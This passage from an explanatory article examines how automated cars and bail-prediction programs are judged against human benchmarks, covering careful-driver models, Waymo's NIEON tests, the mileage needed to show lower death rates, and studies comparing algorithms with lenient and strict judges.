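Suppose the other car is 10 metres per second slower. The modelled driver closes 11.5 metres while reacting and 9.5 metres while braking, so they avoid a collision only if they first notice the car at least 21 metres ahead. Under this model, any closer cut-in is unpreventable, and an automated car that crashes in one has done no worse than a careful driver. If the modelled driver reacted half a second faster, the minimum distance would be 16 metres.

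The other model estimates the danger continuously and brakes in proportion, so it often slows down gently before an emergency develops.

Olleja and colleagues replayed 38 near-crashes from a study that had recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers, replacing each driver's braking with each model's. The volunteers had avoided a collision in all 38. The simpler model generally braked later than they had and crashed in three. The other model braked much earlier than the volunteers, and the researchers judged it overly careful.

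The researchers selected only near-crashes, which favours the humans, but this probably explains little, because only three of the 685 recorded events they started from were crashes. The simpler model therefore seems to drive worse than ordinary people who are paying attention, although the 38 events were probably more dangerous than most of the 685.

Other authorities define the careful driver by training or behaviour. The Department for Transport describes a Dutch proposal in which the reference is someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a May 2026 UK proposal that manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase, using either a reference driver or a set of behaviours. Two manufacturers could then meet the same legal standard by matching different drivers.

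### Waymo's attentive driver

One of Waymo's pre-release tests uses a stricter model. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, call it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its reaction times and evasive manoeuvres come from human data, but the modelled driver never looks away from the conflict. The model also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right in each scenario and keeps the one with the best outcome, while a person has to choose without knowing the outcome.

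The company's cars have to do at least as well as this model in each group of similar scenarios, but not in every individual scenario. The company groups scenarios by the kind of conflict and the other road user involved, so that good results with other cars don't hide bad results with pedestrians.

Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo tested the model in 2022 on reconstructions of real fatal crashes. When it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk, and Waymo's system prevented 93%. The system avoided 12 of the 16 collisions (75%) and the model avoided 10 (62.5%). A difference of two collisions is weak evidence that the system is better. In another set of reconstructions, from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo found that its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

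These figures can't be converted into a crash rate like the 0.67 per million miles. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive, so no such rate exists for NIEON. The scenarios also aren't weighted by how often they occur. A car gets no credit in this test for staying out of emergencies, although it would in the comparison with average drivers.

A city needs the comparison with the average driver to tell whether injuries will fall if these cars replace today's drivers. An engineer needs the attentive model to tell whether the software reacted as well as an alert person could have. Neither comparison settles whether the car drives as well as society expects of a licensed driver, which a regulator has to judge under the "careful and competent" standard.

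### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and more than 40,000 people died on US roads in 2023, or about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about 3.4 deaths in 271 million miles.

A fleet with no deaths needs to drive 240 million miles to show, by the rule of three, that its death rate is below the human one. With one death, it needs 380 million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the fleet would need about 680 million miles if its true rate were 80% below the human rate, and about 15 billion if it were 20% below.

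These figures are rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads. Comparing serious injury rates would give an answer much sooner because serious injuries are more common than deaths. Using them to predict deaths assumes that the cars reduce both by a similar proportion.

### Judges who release different shares of defendants

A bail judge decides whether an arrested defendant goes home or may have to wait in jail for trial. Like Ana, Ben and Cy, each judge has two scores: the share of defendants released, and the number who then miss court or commit a new crime.

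A judge who detains everyone has no failures, so failures alone are not enough to rank judges. A program that only had to match the judge with the fewest failures could pass by detaining everyone. A useful guarantee requires the program to have no more failures than the judges at the same release rate, or to detain no more people at the same number of failures.

Checking this promise requires knowing what detained defendants would have done if released. The records can't show this, because someone in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime on the street. Suppose a program would release ten people whom the judges detained, and detain ten whom the judges released. Five of the ten whom the judges released missed court. Among released defendants with files like those of the detained ten, one in ten missed court, so the swap seems to reduce the number who miss court from five to one. But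 if the judges noticed something in court that isn't in the files, all ten might miss court, and the swap would raise the number from five to ten.

### What lenient judges' records add

Lenient judges fill part of this gap because they release people whom others would detain. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict judge releases 70. The records contain outcomes for all 90 people the lenient judge released. A program can rank these 90 by predicted risk and detain the 20 riskiest, which leaves 70 released, the same number as under the strict judge.

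| Decision-maker | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 70 | 12 |
| Lenient judge, then the program detains 20 more | 70 | 9 |

Every number in the last row comes from recorded outcomes. The method can test a program that is stricter than the lenient judge, but it can't show what would happen if a program released the ten people whom even that judge detained.

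In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this method to records of about 750,000 New York City defendants. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency and found that stricter judges picked their additional detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than detaining only the next-riskiest people. If those judges had followed the program's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in failures with about half as many extra detentions, or a reduction about three quarters larger with the same number of extra detentions.

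Their best-known figures compare the program with the pool of all judges. At the judges' overall detention rate, the program reduced failures by up to 24.7%, or it could detain up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures. These estimates are less secure than the comparison between groups of judges because they infer the outcomes of detained people from those of released people with similar files.

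### Improving on a rule that never varies

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, get advice from a points system called the Public Safety Assessment. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) used this system as the reference and looked for rules that would do no worse.

One part of the assessment flags people at risk of committing a new violent crime. It adds up points for age, the current charge and past convictions, and flags anyone with four or more. A 19-year-old arrested for a violent offence gets three points, and another pending charge adds a fourth. The rule never varies, so a person with four points has no chance of going unflagged. Methods like Kallus and Zhou's therefore can't be used, because they require every kind of case to have had some chance of each decision.

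Ben-Michael and colleagues' method uses the recorded outcomes wherever a new rule gives the same decision as the old one. Where they differ, it assumes the worst outcome that a stated assumption allows. It then chooses the rule with the best worst case. As in robust baseline regret, keeping the old rule is always an option. If the assumption holds, the new rule is therefore no worse than the old one, apart from sampling error.

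The safety guarantee reduces the gain. In a constructed example from the paper, the safe rule improved outcomes by 2.5%, while the best possible rule would have improved them by 4.2%.

The guarantee also depends on how far the designer is willing to extrapolate. The team assumed that the effect of being flagged, or of not being flagged, changes only gradually from one score to the next. They limited this change to three times the largest jump between neighbouring estimates, which allowed 4.7 percentage points per score point for people without a flag and 130 for people with one. A limit of 130 excludes almost nothing, so the method could remove flags but could hardly ever justify adding them. The limit is probably this wide because few people score four points or more.

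The data came from an experiment with 1,891 cases, in which one judge saw the assessment in 948 chosen at random. New violent crime followed in 109 cases. When the team gave such crimes a low enough weight, the safe rule flagged fewer people, in one analysis only those with six points or more. When the weight was high, the rule kept the existing threshold. The data were too noisy to justify any change to the broader recommendation between cash bail and release on a signature.

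The team used 80% confidence intervals in the threshold analysis, so it accepted a much larger chance of failure than the usual 5%. Because only one judge took part, the guarantee covers the points system as that judge used it.

### Objections to the bail comparisons

The comparison between lenient and strict judges depends on who gets which cases. If the lenient judge in the example had easier cases, the program would look better than it is. Suppose the strict judge's defendants were 20% more likely to miss court for reasons unrelated to either judge. With those defendants, the program would have had 10.8 failures instead of nine, and its advantage over the strict judge would have shrunk from 25% to 10%. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges who worked in the same court and period. They could check that the recorded features of the cases were similar, but not the unrecorded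 ones.

The program also builds on the lenient judge's decisions. In the example, the judge chose the first ten people to detain, perhaps partly from what they said in court, and the program chose only the next 20. The figures therefore describe the combined choices of the judge and the program. A program that made all 30 choices from the files might do worse.

People also dispute which outcomes count as harm. New York law at the time told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the main "crime" in the New York study is missing a court date, whether the defendant fled or just forgot. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked other outcomes, and found that violent crime fell too and that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

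Detention harms people who are still legally innocent, and a record of missed hearings and new crimes leaves out the jobs and homes they may lose. Ben-Michael and colleagues include a penalty for strict decisions, but someone has to decide how much it counts relative to a violent crime. In Wisconsin, that choice determined whether the safe rule changed the threshold.
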